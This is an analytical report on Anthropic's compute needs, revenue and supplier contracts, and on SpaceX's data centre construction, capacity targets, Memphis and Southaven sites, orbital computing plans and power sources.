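Talk of heavy demand from Anthropic may also encourage other buyers to commit. Microsoft discussed renting from SpaceX over the summer, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at the same DealBook Summit that he would take capacity if SpaceX had some to rent. But Microsoft and Google are among the few companies that can rent hundreds of thousands of GPUs at once, and both are building their own data centres.

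The second and third readings are compatible because a seller can quote a customer's forecast accurately and leave out its conditions. Together, they explain the evidence best. Showing that the request was firmer would require a signed agreement or a statement from Anthropic that gives dates.

### Whether both accounts can be true

The notes and Musk's statement may be about different capacity. The notes concern the existing agreements, which continue into 2029 unless one side ends them, so "not past mid-2027" can only mean that Anthropic intends to give notice. June 2027 is about the earliest it could be out of both agreements. Musk was talking about additional capacity, most of which SpaceX has not built. Anthropic could end the existing agreements, which are expensive and include many older chips, and sign a new one for Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems at a lower price.

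Price might prevent that. Anthropic wants cheaper compute on long contracts, but Musk said in October that SpaceX would rather rent at close to the current market price than fix a price for years, because he expected compute to become more valuable. One of them would have to compromise to reach a new 10 GW deal. Both accounts would be useful in that negotiation, since Anthropic benefits if SpaceX thinks Anthropic is ready to leave, and SpaceX benefits if its capacity appears to be in demand.

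The notes may also be a garbled version of public information. Someone who heard about the notice periods could easily have written down that the contract runs to mid-2027. Cape Fear Advisors had already predicted on 2 November, from the filings alone, that SpaceX would be the first supplier Anthropic let go. It reasoned that the SpaceX capacity costs more per month than Anthropic's average payments to any other supplier it names, and that no other commitment can end on 90 days' notice. The notes could therefore be right about Anthropic's intentions without containing any inside information.

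The two accounts do conflict if Anthropic told analysts that it would stop using SpaceX altogether. In that case, either Anthropic changed its plans within a week or one of the accounts is wrong. Anthropic's actions in spring 2027 should help to settle this, because it must give notice by about the start of April to leave the second agreement by the end of June.

### Revenue growth and the need for compute

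Anthropic's annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was about $1 billion at the start of 2025. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists the figures Anthropic announced later: about $9 billion at the end of 2025, $14 billion in February 2026 and more than $30 billion by early April. Revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, 86 times that of the last quarter of 2024 and equivalent to $68 billion a year.

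Spending on compute has grown with it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a second-quarter cost of $5.6 billion. The first-quarter figures below are half-year totals minus second-quarter figures.

| 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Compute and infrastructure cost | Compute cost per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | – | about $3.3 billion | about 70 cents |
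| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | 144% | $5.6 billion | 48 cents |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | 47% | $9.9 billion | 58 cents |

Anthropic's compute costs fell relative to revenue in the second quarter and rose in the third. The company told investors that its underlying efficiency was still improving, but that $5.0 billion of expensive short-term compute partly offset the gain. It said these purchases were also the main reason its adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%.

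Anthropic's revenue growth has slowed from a very high rate. Cape Fear Advisors noted that revenue rose by fewer dollars in the third quarter than in the second, the first such slowdown on record. A small part of the revenue may also be at risk, since Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of the nine-month total came from customers who broke its usage policy.

Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic's revenue over the next four quarters would be $81.7 billion if growth kept slowing as sharply as it did between the second and third quarters, and $193.6 billion if growth stayed at 47% a quarter, its third-quarter rate.

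In the slow case, at 58 cents of compute per dollar of revenue, Anthropic would use about $47 billion of compute over the year. It is already committed to paying $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, so it would not need more. In the fast case, revenue reaches $79 billion in the third quarter of 2027, and compute spending by then is about $180 billion a year. That is about $110 billion more than the commitments, enough to rent roughly 9 GW at the ordinary rate of $12 billion per gigawatt, or 4 GW at the rate Anthropic first paid SpaceX.

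This comparison is rough because payments and costs don't fall in exactly the same periods, the commitments increase during the year, and improving efficiency would reduce the need. It still suggests that Anthropic would need about 10 GW more capacity by late 2027 if its growth did not slow at all, and none if growth kept slowing at the recent rate. If 10 GW is the most likely case in Anthropic's own forecast, that forecast either assumes growth will barely slow or extends several years ahead.

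### What Anthropic uses the compute for

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to Downing (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third, or under $3 billion, went to serving customers. Revenue in the same period was $16.3 billion, which is at least about $5.50 for each dollar spent on serving customers.

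Inference is still the use for which a shortage of computing power would hurt Anthropic most, because it would affect customers immediately. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, announced in May that the company would soon start running Claude inference on Colossus. In a post quoted by Techopedia, Brown wrote that "we are going to need to move a lot of atoms" to keep up with demand.

Usage limits are a visible sign that Anthropic is short of computing power. Claude subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee, so Anthropic caps how much each person can use in a given period. In the summer of 2025 it added weekly limits to its existing shorter ones, partly because some subscribers were running its coding tool, Claude Code, around the clock. Limits let a company ration its GPUs without raising prices, but heavy users notice them and can switch to a competitor.

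Agents have greatly increased the amount of computing power that heavy users consume. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, reading files, running programs and checking the results, instead of answering one question. A chat reply might contain 500 tokens. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second for eight hours produces 1.44 million, the equivalent of 2,880 such replies, and it also has to process everything it reads. One customer can run several agents at once. Anthropic's compute needs can therefore rise quickly even when its number of customers doesn't.

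Longer tasks also increase the computing power needed for training. To train a model as an agent, a lab has it attempt the same kinds of task many times and reinforces the attempts that succeed. If one attempt takes hours, every round of training requires a great many hours of running the model. The lab also needs GPUs for smaller experiments, most of which never become products, and for testing models before release.

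Anthropic uses most of its compute for research, so if a supplier fails to deliver, the company can divert a large amount to other uses, though this would slow progress on the next model. Anthropic still treats a shortage of compute as a serious risk, and tells investors that its ability to develop and deploy models depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute".

### The other suppliers

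Anthropic's largest minimum commitments are $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). It has to pay these amounts whether or not it uses the capacity, unless the supplier breaks the contract or, in Microsoft's case, fails to deliver part of the capacity. The commitments come to about $34 billion a year if spread evenly over each contract, a little less than the $37 billion a year that SpaceX will charge at full delivery.

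Google and Amazon supply AI chips that they design themselves, called TPUs and Trainium respectively. Broadcom, a chip company that helps Google develop TPUs, has also become a major supplier to Anthropic. *AI: Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill* (Parekh, 2026) put the Broadcom TPUs at more than $160 billion, using a draft of the prospectus from October. The gigawatt figures for Amazon, Google and Broadcom come from a mid-2026 list in InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*.

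Several smaller companies supply the rest. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a twenty-year lease on a TeraWulf campus in Kentucky and a deal with CoreWeave. The firm's *Adding it Up* (2026) reports about $11.6 billion committed to Akamai, which Anthropic's prospectus does not mention by name.

| Supplier | Chips | Capacity | Amount | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU | – | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
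| Google, further capacity | TPU | – | $125 billion to $150 billion (estimate) | 2028 to 2031 |
| Google and Broadcom | TPU | about 3.5 GW | more than $160 billion for the Broadcom TPUs | 2027 to 2031 |
| Amazon | Trainium | up to 5 GW | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | – | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 |
| SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | 1 to 1.6 GW (estimate) | up to $120.5 billion | full delivery December 2026, into 2029 |
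| Nscale and Lambda | – | – | up to $86 billion | – |
| AMD | AMD GPUs | first 1 GW | – | first half of 2027 |
| TeraWulf | building and power only | 401 MW | – | delivery in 2027 and 2028 |
| Akamai | – | – | about $11.6 billion | – |
| CoreWeave | – | – | $6.8 billion (reported) | – |

These rows overlap and mix minimums, ceilings and estimates, so their sum would be misleading. Anthropic puts its total purchase and lease obligations, most of them for compute, at $900.9 billion. About half of that falls due after 2030.

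Anthropic is also arranging data centres for its own use under a programme called Anthropic Direct. Partners find the land and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic leases the chips inside. Forlini puts the lease payments at $125.2 billion over five years. Anthropic hopes to depend less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three have invested in Anthropic and buy its models, but like SpaceX they are both suppliers and rivals, and they could put their own needs first when compute is short.

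Anthropic has written software that spreads its work across TPUs, Trainium chips and both makes of GPU. This makes SpaceX easier to replace, because another supplier wouldn't have to provide Nvidia chips.

Anthropic had contracted 15 GW of capacity by October 2026. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026), which takes that figure from The Information, could trace between 5.9 GW and 9.6 GW of it to specific sites. Another 10 GW would raise the contracted total by two-thirds, and it is more than all the capacity the group could trace. The amount would be less surprising over a longer period, since some analysts expect Anthropic to secure 30 GW by 2030.

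Anthropic's third-quarter costs suggest that it has roughly 2 to 2.5 GW running today, if its short-term compute cost about $28 billion per gigawatt per year and the rest cost the usual $12 billion. The estimate could easily be off by a gigawatt, because TPUs and Trainium chips have different prices and the costs include some infrastructure besides chips. On that estimate, the 10 GW that Musk mentioned is four or five times all the compute Anthropic was paying for in the summer of 2026.

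### Why Anthropic pays more for compute that arrives sooner

Anthropic can't use contracted capacity to serve customers until it is delivered, and much of its cheaper compute arrives in 2027 or later. Some of it may be late. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments are subject to termination rights or to conditions, such as a supplier finding finance or a site. Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of that after September 2027. Lambda, for example, has to secure the lease on a facility or $34.9 billion of its deal ends. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from others was behind schedule.

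Suppose Anthropic can rent one gigawatt for inference now for $28 billion a year, or wait two years and pay $12 billion a year. Waiting saves $16 billion for each year of use. But if serving compute at the ordinary price of $12 billion a gigawatt brings in $5.50 of revenue per dollar spent, as it did in the first half of 2026, the gigawatt earns about $66 billion a year. Anthropic would then give up $38 billion, after rent, for each year it waits. Renting now is better as long as customers are ready to use the capacity.

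The argument depends heavily on that condition. New capacity probably earns less than the average, because the most valuable work gets served first. At the rent in this example, and ignoring other costs, revenue from the extra gigawatt could fall by a little over half before Anthropic lost money on it. But customers who leave because of usage limits may not come back, so waiting to add capacity can reduce revenue even after the shortage ends.

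Anthropic also gets flexibility for the higher price. It must pay Google and Amazon their minimums even if demand collapses or a new law leaves it with chips it cannot use. With SpaceX, it can leave on short notice after the opening periods. Anthropic's revenue over the next four quarters could plausibly be $80 billion or $190 billion, so it makes sense to use long contracts for the computing power it would need in the low case and rent the rest for short periods.

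Large connected clusters may be especially scarce. Musk said on 28 November that rents were falling for clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs but still rising, sometimes steeply, for the large high-bandwidth clusters used in training. This is again the seller's description of the market, but it is plausible because far fewer companies can connect 100,000 GPUs than can fill a room with them.

These reasons explain the $3.1 billion a month better than they explain another 10 GW. SpaceX had only 1.7 GW installed at the end of September, so it can't deliver 10 GW within months. Most of a 10 GW order would arrive in late 2027 or in 2028, when Anthropic also expects more capacity from Amazon, Google, Broadcom and its own leased data centres. Unless those suppliers were late, Anthropic would have little reason to pay extra for speed, and SpaceX would have to bring its prices much closer to theirs.

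## The building sites and the capacity targets

SpaceX would have to build several times the 1.7 GW it had at the end of September 2026 before it could supply another 10 GW to anyone. Its recent building speed makes a large increase believable. But according to an outside count, more than half of the 13 GW it expects by the end of 2027 had not been started by early November. To reach the target, it would have to add capacity in 2027 about seven times as fast as it did between March and September.

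### Installed capacity

SpaceX calculates its nameplate capacity from the GPUs installed on the last day of each quarter. Cape Fear Advisors, which took the method from the company's second-quarter report, notes that the figure excludes cooling and electrical losses. The figure is not part of the audited accounts and is specific to SpaceX, so it is better for comparing SpaceX's capacity between quarters than for comparing SpaceX with its competitors.

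| Date | Nameplate capacity | Average added per month since the row above | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 0.4 GW | – | Reported |
| End of September 2025 | 0.6 GW | 0.07 GW | Reported |
| End of March 2026 | 1.0 GW | 0.07 GW | Reported |
| End of June 2026 | 1.4 GW | 0.13 GW | Reported |
| End of September 2026 | 1.7 GW | 0.10 GW | Reported |
| End of October 2026 | about 2 to 2.2 GW | 0.3 to 0.5 GW | Stated on 20 October |
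| End of December 2026 | 2.5 to 3 GW | 0.15 to 0.5 GW | Forecast |

The latest available figure is for October. It comes from SpaceX's earnings call on 20 October, when Bret Johnsen, the chief financial officer, told analysts what capacity to expect at the end of the month. Two published transcripts give the figure as 2.2 GW and another as nearly 2 GW. These can be checked against the rate at which SpaceX was bringing GB300 GPUs online, which was roughly 200,000 a month according to the same call. At 1.94 kW each, as calculated earlier from the rack's power draw, a month's additions would have used 0.39 GW and taken SpaceX from 1.7 GW to about 2.1 GW. Cape Fear Advisors allowed for lower power per chip and thinks the figure of nearly 2 GW fits better.

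*Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the Memphis complexes held 670,000 AI chips with a computing load of 1.29 GW. That is 1.93 kW per chip, almost exactly a GB300's share of its rack's power. The estimate is 8% below SpaceX's figure for June and 24% below its figure for the end of September, two weeks after Heffernan wrote. Some of the gap may come from a delay between chips arriving and outsiders noticing them. The estimate is close enough to SpaceX's figures to suggest that the company isn't greatly exaggerating what it has installed.

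### The targets for 2027

Musk has given at least seven capacity figures for 2027 since August. Some are for chips and others are for the power and cooling to run them, and only some include what SpaceX already has.

| Date of statement | Figure for 2027 | Added or cumulative | Chips or power and cooling | How firmly Musk put it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August | closer to 10 GW than to 5 GW | Cumulative | Chips | Expected |
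| 4 August | 20 GW, of which about 15 GW likely on time | Cumulative | Power and cooling | Tentative target |
| By 13 August, to staff | 10 GW | Cumulative | Chips | Aim |
| 20 October | 10 GW | Added | Chips | "Highly confident" |
| 20 October | at least 13 GW | Cumulative | Chips | Would be surprised by less |
| 20 October | 20 GW | Added | Power and cooling | Difficult but not impossible |
| 20 October | over 20 GW | Probably cumulative | Chips | A small possibility |
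| November | at least 13 GW | Cumulative | Chips | Expected |

Most of the confusion about the targets comes from the figure of 10 GW, which has referred to three different amounts. In August, it was the total capacity that SpaceX hoped to have at the end of 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says xAI will increase data center capacity 7x by 2027* describes this as a sevenfold increase from 1.4 GW. Heffernan's *SpaceX* (2026) still gave 10 GW as the end-of-2027 total on 16 October. Four days later, 10 GW became the amount that SpaceX would add during 2027, which raised its target by about 3 GW. 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026) ("SpaceX third-quarter call") used the word "added" in its headline. In November, 10 GW was also the amount Musk thought Anthropic would want, which IBTimes UK distinguished from SpaceX's own expansion plans.

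Other reports don't clearly separate SpaceX's existing capacity from the capacity it expects. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute*, published on 5 November, adds the 10 GW to an "existing" 3 GW. SpaceX had about 2 GW at the time, and 3 GW was the upper end of its forecast for the end of December.

Musk's August figures for power and cooling were 20 GW, and 15 GW if perhaps a quarter of the projects ran late. *SpaceXAI and Southaven agree to $40M land swap* (Strebig, 2026) misreported them as 20 GW of "energy demand" that SpaceX wanted by 2027, 15 GW of which would come from a power plant.

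The power target probably had to rise along with the chip target. At the 15% overhead assumed earlier, 13 GW of chips needs about 15 GW of supply, which is all the power Musk expected in August. In October the plan became 20 GW of new power and cooling on top of what SpaceX already had. If a quarter of that ran late, SpaceX would still have 15 GW of new supply plus its existing supply, a modest margin over what the chips need.

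None of these figures is a promise to a customer. In its October results, SpaceX listed its ability to expand nameplate compute among its forward-looking statements, a label companies use to limit their liability for forecasts that prove wrong.

### The sites

Most of SpaceX's computing capacity is within a few miles of the Tennessee-Mississippi border, as is most of the construction that outsiders have identified by name. Strebig provides most of the addresses, and the sizes of the two operating sites are from figures given earlier.

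| Site | Location | Size | Work began | Planned finish | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus | 3231 Paul R. Lowry Road, Memphis | 300 MW | 2024 | – | Running |
| Colossus II, main building | 5420 Tulane Road, Memphis | about 1.4 GW in September (estimate) | 2025 | – | Running |
| Macrohardrr | 2400 Stateline Road, Southaven | Not disclosed | By August 2026 | Not disclosed | Under construction when last reported, in September |
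| MiniHard | 5414 Tulane Road, Memphis | Not disclosed | By June 2026 | About November 2026 | Probably complete, opening unconfirmed |
| Gun Range | Southaven, probably 8425 Tulane Road | about 660,000 square feet | About September 2026 | End of November 2026 | Due to be running, opening unconfirmed |
| Spam | Southaven, at a meat plant | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | December 2026 | Under construction |
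| Starbase | South Texas | Not disclosed | Autumn 2026 | Not disclosed | Probably under construction |
| TeraFab data centre | Grimes County, Texas | Not disclosed | – | – | Possible |

The estimate for Colossus II is SpaceX's September total minus the first Colossus's share. It assumes no other building had opened by then, which fits Strebig's list from early September, which shows only those two sites operating.

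Colossus II began as one building and is now a group of buildings on both sides of the state line. MiniHard is next door to the original. In *Elon Is Doing It Again*, the SemiAnalysis report on SpaceX's construction, Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) say they told subscribers on 23 June that work on MiniHard was already under way. They estimate its construction time at about five months, so it should have been finished around November.

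The clearest public record is for the site that is probably Gun Range. Southaven used to train its police and firefighters on 51 acres along Tulane Road, directly across from SpaceX's power plant. The city traded that land to MZX Tech, a SpaceXAI affiliate, for 69 acres elsewhere and $40 million for new city facilities. On 1 September the mayor and aldermen approved the design of a "data storage warehouse" there. Strebig doesn't use the name Gun Range, but an old police training ground just south of the border fits both the name and the newly bought plot that Knuhtsen and colleagues describe well.

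The finish date for Gun Range is uncertain. Around the start of November, Musk wrote on X that the site was on track to be operational by the end of the month, three months after the city approved the design. Knuhtsen and colleagues expected construction to take about four months, which would put completion around the turn of the year if work began only after the approval. Musk may have meant that the first hall would be running, not that the building would be full.

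Musk's post also gave December as Spam's opening date. Harress (2026), in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*, had asked SpaceXAI, eight Southaven officials and the state's environmental regulator to confirm the plans for Spam, and none of them did. The name comes from the tinned-meat factory that the data centre will "eventually" replace. That word is hard to reconcile with a December opening, unless SpaceX is reusing part of the factory or opening the site in stages. ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026) ("Spam and Gun Range") also places both sites in Southaven. Harress expects the Southaven development to include six data centres. That count may include the Tennessee sites, since the table lists six sites across Memphis and Southaven.

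Less is known about SpaceX's expansion beyond Memphis. On 14 September, Knuhtsen and colleagues told subscribers they had found over 2 GW of new sites at Colossus II and Starbase together, before any of the data halls had been built. Starbase is the campus on the Texas coast where SpaceX builds and launches Starship, its largest rocket. They have since published a satellite image of Starbase from 29 October, and describe SpaceX turning parts of its rocket campuses into data centres. The split of the 2 GW between Mississippi, Tennessee and Texas isn't public.

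TeraFab, a planned chip factory in Texas with 100 million square feet of floor space, is the least certain of the sites. SpaceX expects it to produce chips in volume in 2028. Knuhtsen and colleagues think it will likely have a data centre too, citing a recording of SpaceX representatives talking to Grimes County officials. They also think SpaceX would build the data centre for outside tenants. If they are right, it could matter a good deal to a customer of Anthropic's size, but probably not in 2027.

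SpaceX reports a single capacity total for all its sites, so its accounts may never show exactly when each building opened. The end-of-December figure will still be a fair test of whether MiniHard, Gun Range and Spam are roughly on schedule.

### How SpaceX builds in four or five months

A developer usually finds land, applies for a grid connection, gets permits, puts up the building, fits the power and cooling equipment, and then installs the chips. This usually takes two years, much of it spent waiting, especially for the grid connection. SpaceX saves time mostly by overlapping these steps or avoiding them.

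The biggest saving is probably on electricity. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that SpaceX often starts a building before it knows where all the power will come from. By their count, Musk's companies control a little over 8 GW of power for more than 9 GW of data centres. Temporary gas turbines cover the gap. Gaffney (2026), in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*, counts dozens of them.

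Where it can, SpaceX also chooses sites with existing buildings or infrastructure. It put the first Colossus in a disused appliance factory in 2024 and had it running in 122 days. Spam reuses a meat plant, and Starbase already has roads, industrial buildings and a large workforce. Gun Range is a new building, but it is across the road from a power plant that SpaceX already runs. Having several sites this close together probably also helps with staffing. MiniHard, Gun Range and Spam were all due to finish within about two months of one another, so electricians and pipefitters can move from one to the next without leaving the area.

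Local approval has been quick. Southaven's zoning rules allow storage warehouses on industrial land and count "data storage" as a warehouse use, so a data centre needs no special permission. The planning commission approved the Tulane Road building unanimously. Charlie Hoots, the only alderman to vote against the design, complained to Strebig that without a data centre ordinance "we don't have any control of it". SpaceX can't count on the same treatment everywhere, as the neighbouring city of Olive Branch passed significant restrictions on data centres two weeks before Southaven's vote.

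SpaceX also spends money on labour to save time. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026) describes an internal email, first reported by Business Insider, in which SpaceX offered employees a 20% premium for six-week assignments in Memphis and Southaven. SpaceX is also trying to buy hundreds of houses near Colossus II, which Knuhtsen and colleagues explain as a way both to settle noise complaints and to house construction workers.

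Musk's own explanation is engineering talent. Fortune's *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* (2026) covers the August call, on which Musk compared SpaceX building data centres to the New York Yankees playing a children's baseball team. He thinks rockets are so much harder that even a little of what SpaceX learned from them helps a lot. Musk named no particular technique, which makes the claim hard to assess. One plausible reason it could be true is that a rocket company is used to making its own parts when suppliers are slow. Cape Fear Advisors mentions that SpaceX now casts its own turbine blades, and turbines are among the items other data centre builders wait longest for.

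SpaceX may save more time in 2027 by standardising its equipment. It has decided to buy only Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems from now on, so it can repeat one layout for power, cooling and cabling in every new hall.

SpaceXAI's fast construction has led to legal trouble. Mississippi is seeking penalties from the company for building data centres without the right permits. *SpaceX AI in talks with Mississippi regulators over data center issues* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that $6.1 million is at stake. That is less than two hours of Anthropic's rent at the full rate, so a fine that size is unlikely to slow SpaceXAI down.

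The four or five months cover only construction, and SpaceX still has to fill each finished building with chips. At 200,000 GB300s a month, filling a 500 MW building would take about five weeks, even if every chip went there. With three or more buildings finishing at about the same time, some halls will probably be partly empty for a while.

### What SemiAnalysis has counted

As of early November, Knuhtsen and colleagues had identified more than 9 GW of capacity across SpaceX's sites, including 3.6 GW under construction. They think SpaceX could reach 13 GW by the end of 2027. By their comparison, SpaceX would build roughly as much data centre capacity in a year and a half as Google has built since 1999.

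Analysts work from dated satellite images, local government filings and contacts in the supply chain. They compare images of a site taken some weeks apart to see how quickly the ground is cleared and the walls go up, and they can estimate a hall's power from its floor area and the cooling equipment beside it. Filings give the owner, the address and often the building's size. The method works well for buildings but badly for chips, because they are indoors. It also can't show whether a site that exists only in a filing will ever open.

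SemiAnalysis sells the detailed version of this data to subscribers, including investors, and the public article is partly an advertisement for it. Only subscribers get the list of sites with each one's capacity, which others would need to check the total. That is a reason for some caution, though a firm that sells forecasts also suffers if they are badly wrong. Its record on SpaceX has been good so far. Its June note to subscribers mentioned an order for 5 to 10 GW of extra equipment for 2027, six weeks before Musk gave analysts a similar number.

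Adding the 3.6 GW to the 2 GW or so that SpaceX had installed gives about 5.7 GW. Another 7.3 GW would have to come from sites where SpaceX hadn't started building in early November. A company that can finish a building in five months could start one in July 2027 and still meet the deadline, so this is a smaller problem for the target than the 9 GW total. SpaceX still needs about 4 GW at sites that nobody outside the company has found if that total includes the existing data centres, or about 2 GW if it doesn't.

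### The pace that 10 GW requires

To add 10 GW in twelve months, SpaceX would have to add 0.83 GW a month, the equivalent of the first Colossus site every eleven days. It added 0.12 GW a month from March to September 2026 and 0.3 to 0.5 GW in October.

| If SpaceX keeps up this pace through 2027 | Added per month | Added in 2027 | Total at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to September 2026 | 0.12 GW | 1.4 GW | 3.9 to 4.4 GW |
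| October 2026 | 0.3 to 0.5 GW | 3.6 to 6 GW | 6.1 to 9 GW |
| Pace needed to add 10 GW | 0.83 GW | 10 GW | 12.5 to 13 GW |

October's pace is the better guide to what SpaceX can do now, though it covers only one month and the figure was a forecast when Johnsen gave it. Holding that pace would roughly triple the installed total by the end of 2027 but leave it well short of 13 GW. To reach 13 GW by then, SpaceX needs to move about two to three times faster than in October, which means installing some 430,000 GB300s a month instead of 200,000.

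SpaceX is unlikely to add the same amount every month. If capacity grew by a constant percentage, it would have to grow by about 47% a quarter to get from 2.75 GW to 13 GW, and over 4 GW would arrive between October and December 2027. A three-month delay would then leave SpaceX with about 9 GW at the end of the year, which would be a remarkable amount of construction but clearly short of the target. The delay may not matter very much to a customer who needs the capacity, but it would matter to anyone who had lent SpaceX money against 2027 revenue.

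### Earlier deadlines and the sceptics' case

Musk's dates for Colossus II have slipped before. In January 2026 he wrote on X that it was already the world's first gigawatt training cluster and would reach 1.5 GW in April. SpaceX later reported 1 GW at the end of March for all its sites together. Subtracting 0.3 GW for the first Colossus leaves 0.7 GW at Colossus II, and the same subtraction gives 1.1 GW in June and 1.4 GW in September. So Colossus II passed 1 GW in the spring and probably passed 1.5 GW in October, about six months late. If Musk was including power for cooling, the delay was a few months shorter.

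The target that SpaceX gave investors in August has done better. The company expected to finish 2026 with more than 2 GW, and by October it expected to reach roughly that level two months early. One success doesn't prove much, but it is reasonable to give more weight to what SpaceX tells shareholders on an earnings call than to what Musk posts. The 13 GW target comes from an earnings call, but it is much larger and further away than the 2 GW target.

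Many people told Knuhtsen and colleagues that even 10 GW was impossible. Cost is one reason for doubt. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that reaching 13 GW would cost at least $225 billion in 2027 alone. Supply is another, since Musk said in August that memory chip output was growing by about 20% a year while demand tripled. The August targets didn't persuade investors either. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* reported that the shares fell by as much as 11% after the August call, although revenue had nearly doubled. Hoots had a similar worry about Southaven, saying that "a lot of stuff is going on and nothing is finished."

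The most serious objection is that SpaceX's allowance for delays would not cover a problem that affects most of its sites at once. Starting 20 GW of projects to have 15 GW on time works if the projects are late for unrelated reasons, such as a transformer failing at one site and bad weather at another. But SpaceX's sites share one chip supplier, use the same few kinds of turbine, and in several cases depend on the same state regulator. A court order against temporary turbines in Mississippi, or a fault in the first Vera Rubin systems, could hold up most of them. Building in Texas as well reduces only the first of these risks.

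On the evidence up to early December, SpaceX looks more likely to have 6 to 9 GW of capacity by the end of 2027 than 13 GW. It would reach that range by continuing at October's pace, and its known sites have enough room. If it rented out half, as Musk expects, outside customers would share 3 to 4.5 GW, and Anthropic and Google already account for a large part of that.

### Starmind, the computing satellites

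SpaceX also plans to put AI computers in orbit, on satellites called Starmind. Musk told analysts in August that each would be essentially an optimised version of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, the successor to the 72-GPU rack that SpaceX uses now. He said launches would begin in 2027. According to Forkast, the first model is called the Starmind AI1 and its computer is Nvidia's Space-1 Vera Rubin module. The satellites would use solar panels instead of a power plant, and their noise would not disturb neighbours.

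The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, has invited public comment on an orbital data centre of up to one million satellites. If each satellite drew 140 kW, like a GB300 rack, one gigawatt would take about 7,100 satellites, and a million would draw 140 GW. SpaceX had about 10,200 working Starlink satellites in orbit at the end of June, after seven years of launches. Even one gigawatt in orbit would therefore be a very large project, especially as a computing satellite, with its solar panels and radiators, is likely to be considerably heavier than the Starlinks now in orbit.

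SpaceX will probably need Starship to launch Starmind in large numbers. As of the August call, Starship had not yet carried a working satellite to its operational orbit.

Starmind contributes nothing to the 2027 targets. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX Could Add About 10 Gigawatts of Ground AI Capacity* (2026) states that October's 10 GW is on land, and together with the roughly 3 GW expected at the end of 2026, this accounts for the whole 13 GW. The satellites may affect the data centres before supplying any capacity, because Musk thinks their computer is simpler and cheaper than Nvidia's standard rack and wants to install the same design on the ground. At the start of November, the FCC had not given SpaceX permission to operate the orbital data centre.

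## How the sites get their electricity

SpaceX can finish a data centre in four or five months, but a utility usually needs years to connect one that draws a gigawatt. So far SpaceX has made most of its own electricity from natural gas at Southaven, and it is now adding grid power and a very large battery. The publicly known power sources around Memphis should be able to run about 2 to 2.8 GW of chips by mid-2027. That is roughly what SpaceX expects to have installed at the end of 2026, so most of the 2027 expansion depends on power whose source isn't public.

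### Why a grid connection takes years

The power plants on a grid have to produce as much electricity as customers use at every moment. When a customer asks for a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, the utility first simulates its network to check whether it could still supply everyone on the hottest day of the year with an important line out of service. If it couldn't, it has to plan new lines and substations, get land and permissions, order transformers that can take two years or more to arrive, and build everything. Other large customers are usually asking for power at the same time, and the result of each study depends on which of them go ahead.

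The utility may also need new power plants. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federally owned company that generates most of the power around Memphis, is already selling to data centres under a new tariff for large loads. *TVA touts $1.7B data center deal under new large-load tariff* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that TVA has permission to build a small reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee but has not decided whether to do so. That design produces about 300 MW, so a gigawatt would take three or four reactors.

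Customers can pay to speed up some of this work, but not every step. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) reports that SpaceX is planning a 6 GW site called Colossus 3 in Cochise County, Arizona, where the company says it would pay for $3.6 billion of grid upgrades. That is $600 million per gigawatt, which is cheap compared with the chips.

A company that generates electricity beside its data centre can skip most of these steps, because the power never enters the public network. It still needs a gas pipeline, turbines and an air permit. An energy analyst quoted in *AI data centres are bringing old aircraft engines back to life* (Udinmwen, 2026) described the appeal as "all about getting power as fast as possible". American data centre developers plan to build 177 GW of gas plants for their own use, according to Better Data Center Project.

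The disadvantage is that the owner has to provide its own backup. If one power plant on a large grid fails, hundreds of others can make up the difference. A data centre running on its own turbines needs spare ones, or has to slow its chips down when a turbine stops.

### From the gas pipeline to the chip

A gas turbine works like a jet engine. It compresses air, burns gas in it, and uses the hot exhaust to spin a shaft, which turns a generator. SpaceX uses several kinds. Truck-mounted turbines arrive on trailers almost fully assembled and can be running within weeks. Permanent turbines sit on concrete foundations and take longer to install, but they are usually easier to fit with pollution controls.

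SpaceX has also installed eight turbines converted from old aircraft engines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines*. A common turbine of this type produces about 48 MW. If SpaceX's are that size, the eight can supply about 380 MW.

Most turbines at data centres are simple-cycle, which means their hot exhaust goes up the stack. A combined-cycle plant uses the exhaust to boil water and drives a second turbine with the steam. It turns 55% to 60% of the gas's energy into electricity, compared with about 36% for a typical simple-cycle plant. But the steam equipment adds a year or more to construction, so companies that need power quickly accept higher fuel bills.

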